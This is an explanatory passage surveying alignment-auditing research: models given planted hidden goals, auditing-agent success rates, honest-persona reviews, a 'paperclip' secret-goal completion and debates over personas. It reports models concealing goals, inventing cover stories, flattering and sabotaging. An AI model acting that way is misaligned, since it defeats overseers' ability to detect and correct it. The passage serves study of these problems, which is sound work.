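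*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the original model's goal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that when automated agents later played the same game, winning depended on searching the training data and using tools to read the network's internals. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, partly because agents tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do less well on unfamiliar models.

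### What other voices disclosed

The 2025 study also tested whether the model would disclose its secret when writing as someone other than the Assistant. In one method, the model wrote the user's next message, and in another, it completed a passage about the assistant, such as an explanation of why the assistant kept putting chocolate in recipes. The model disclosed information about the biases in 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the passages.

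This fits the forum's distinction between a network and its characters, because the network could write speakers who revealed what the Assistant had learned to hide. But those speakers only needed to know about the biases, and may not have shared the aim of exploiting them. In a sample from the replication, taken before the third stage of training, the generated user complained about the Assistant's unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies of the habit, but the user's own message contained no such decimals.

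After the third stage, both methods failed on the replicated model, with disclosures close to zero. The training had not targeted either method, so teaching the Assistant to keep a secret also affected what other speakers wrote. The original team had used reinforcement learning, while Sheshadri and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody has shown that this difference in training explains the different results.

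The replicated model also learned a cover story. Before the third stage, when a user asked why it had given the efficiency of photosynthesis both as 3.5% and as odds of about 1:28, the model blamed flaws in reward models. Afterwards, it called the odds format a helpful way to express probabilities. The car dealer's lies depend on what each buyer knows, but the model could give this explanation to any user, so comparing conversations would not necessarily reveal that it is false.

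Traces of the goal remained in the network. The team found a feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and in the documents describing those biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who saw it active might not have recognised what it meant.

Dietz and colleagues got the replicated model to disclose much more by training an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model answered with these weights off, and the persona then reviewed the answer with them on. The persona detected 96.6% of answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model admitted to none. The results barely changed when the persona's training left out every topic related to reward hacking. An ordinary Llama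 model, which had never learned about the biases, detected 46.1%.

The reviews often named the bias involved, so the knowledge had survived the training to conceal it. It is less clear whether the persona was reporting why the model had written an answer. A reviewer who knows the 52 biases could recognise them in any text, and the ordinary Llama model used for comparison lacked that knowledge. A better comparison would have the honest persona review similar answers from a model without the goal. Dietz and colleagues also expected more accurate reports when they left the internal states behind the original answer unaltered, but overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%. Leaving those states unaltered also limited what the extra weights could learn, so the result does not settle the question.

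### Audits of many planted behaviours

*AuditBench* extends the test to 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a wish for users to become emotionally attached. The team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B using either descriptions or demonstrations of it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

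| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that begin with words supplied to the model | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used another model to generate varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

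One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everybody else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator had a lead to test. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a model trained on demonstrations. That training graded only the Assistant's messages, but it also changed what the model wrote for users.

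Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. A goal learned as a habit may thus be harder to uncover than one the model has read about.

Pushing activations towards honesty did harm because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Confessions, like denials, therefore need to be checked against behaviour.

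Models that don't try to hide their goals are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and did not flag either of two harmless models. Researchers had planted the goals in all of these audits, and goals that arise by accident may be more spread out in the network and harder to find.

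### The paperclip answer

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", added that it could still be helpful while keeping its objective secret, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

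A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded this goal. They think the network represented the Assistant as an AI and so gave it the sort of secret goal that AIs have in stories.

The example is weak evidence of a lasting aim because the researchers had already written in their opening that a secret goal existed, and the model only had to fill in what it was. If a novelist wrote "The butler hid the" and a friend finished the sentence with "knife", the answer would reveal little about the friend. The rest of the reply also did nothing to promote paperclips.

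Evidence of a lasting aim would be the model mentioning or pursuing the same goal without such an opening, in unrelated conversations and across repeated samples, and sometimes doing its assigned task worse for the sake of that goal. As a control, researchers could start the same reasoning with a secret fear or a secret hobby, to see how readily the model makes up something to fit the opening.

The answer does show that a short piece of text can call up a scheming character in a model trained to be helpful. Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, so such a character can appear before training suppresses it.

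### A shoggoth or an operating system?

A popular image among people who work on AI shows a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature, wearing a friendly mask that represents the Assistant. On this view, the network has its own aims, plays the Assistant because that serves them, and could one day stop. Marks and colleagues contrast this with the *operating system* view, on which the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and any aims belong to the characters. Understanding the Assistant would then be enough to predict what the system will do, apart from errors in how the engine runs it.

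They also describe positions in between. A simple mechanism could learn to switch between personas until one held the user's interest. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas had that aim. Or the network could be generating a story in which a helpful assistant becomes corrupted, even though the assistant doesn't plan to. Nardo's disguised rebel could be part of such a story.

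A system could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth, so a search for a dishonest persona would find nothing.

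The available evidence counts against the extreme versions of both views. Outside the chat format, Claude usually continues a document, as it did with the request for a poem about cats, and Marks and colleagues see no sign of a coherent goal in this behaviour. Yet in the coin-flip test, the model favoured the Assistant's preferred task even though it was writing the user's message. When given a plain document that began as instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time. Marks and colleagues do not think these observations settle whether the network has preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits leak into other text.

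Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the Assistant's preferences. If it preferred poetry to arithmetic, for example, they could train it to prefer arithmetic and then repeat the coin-flip test with those two tasks. If the coin still favoured poetry, something other than the Assistant's current preference would have to be responsible. If it now favoured arithmetic, leakage would be more likely, although the training might also have changed a separate preference in the network.

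Researchers could also have one network write many characters with conflicting aims and check whether it keeps bringing about the same outcome whoever is speaking. A shared habit, such as flattery, could also produce a recurring outcome, so they would then block the usual route to it. Only a network with a goal should then find another route. This test could still miss a network that concealed its aims until some rare opportunity, so researchers would have to look for those aims in its activations. If the aims were as alien as the shoggoth image suggests, features that represent familiar human traits might not help much.

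Agency without a persona is possible, since programs such as AlphaZero play to win without having been trained on any text about characters. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to reuse characters the language model can already write, because that is a simple way to produce the desired answers. They also expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of agency more opportunity to develop. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression was that the persona selection model had not become worse at predicting assistants' behavior.
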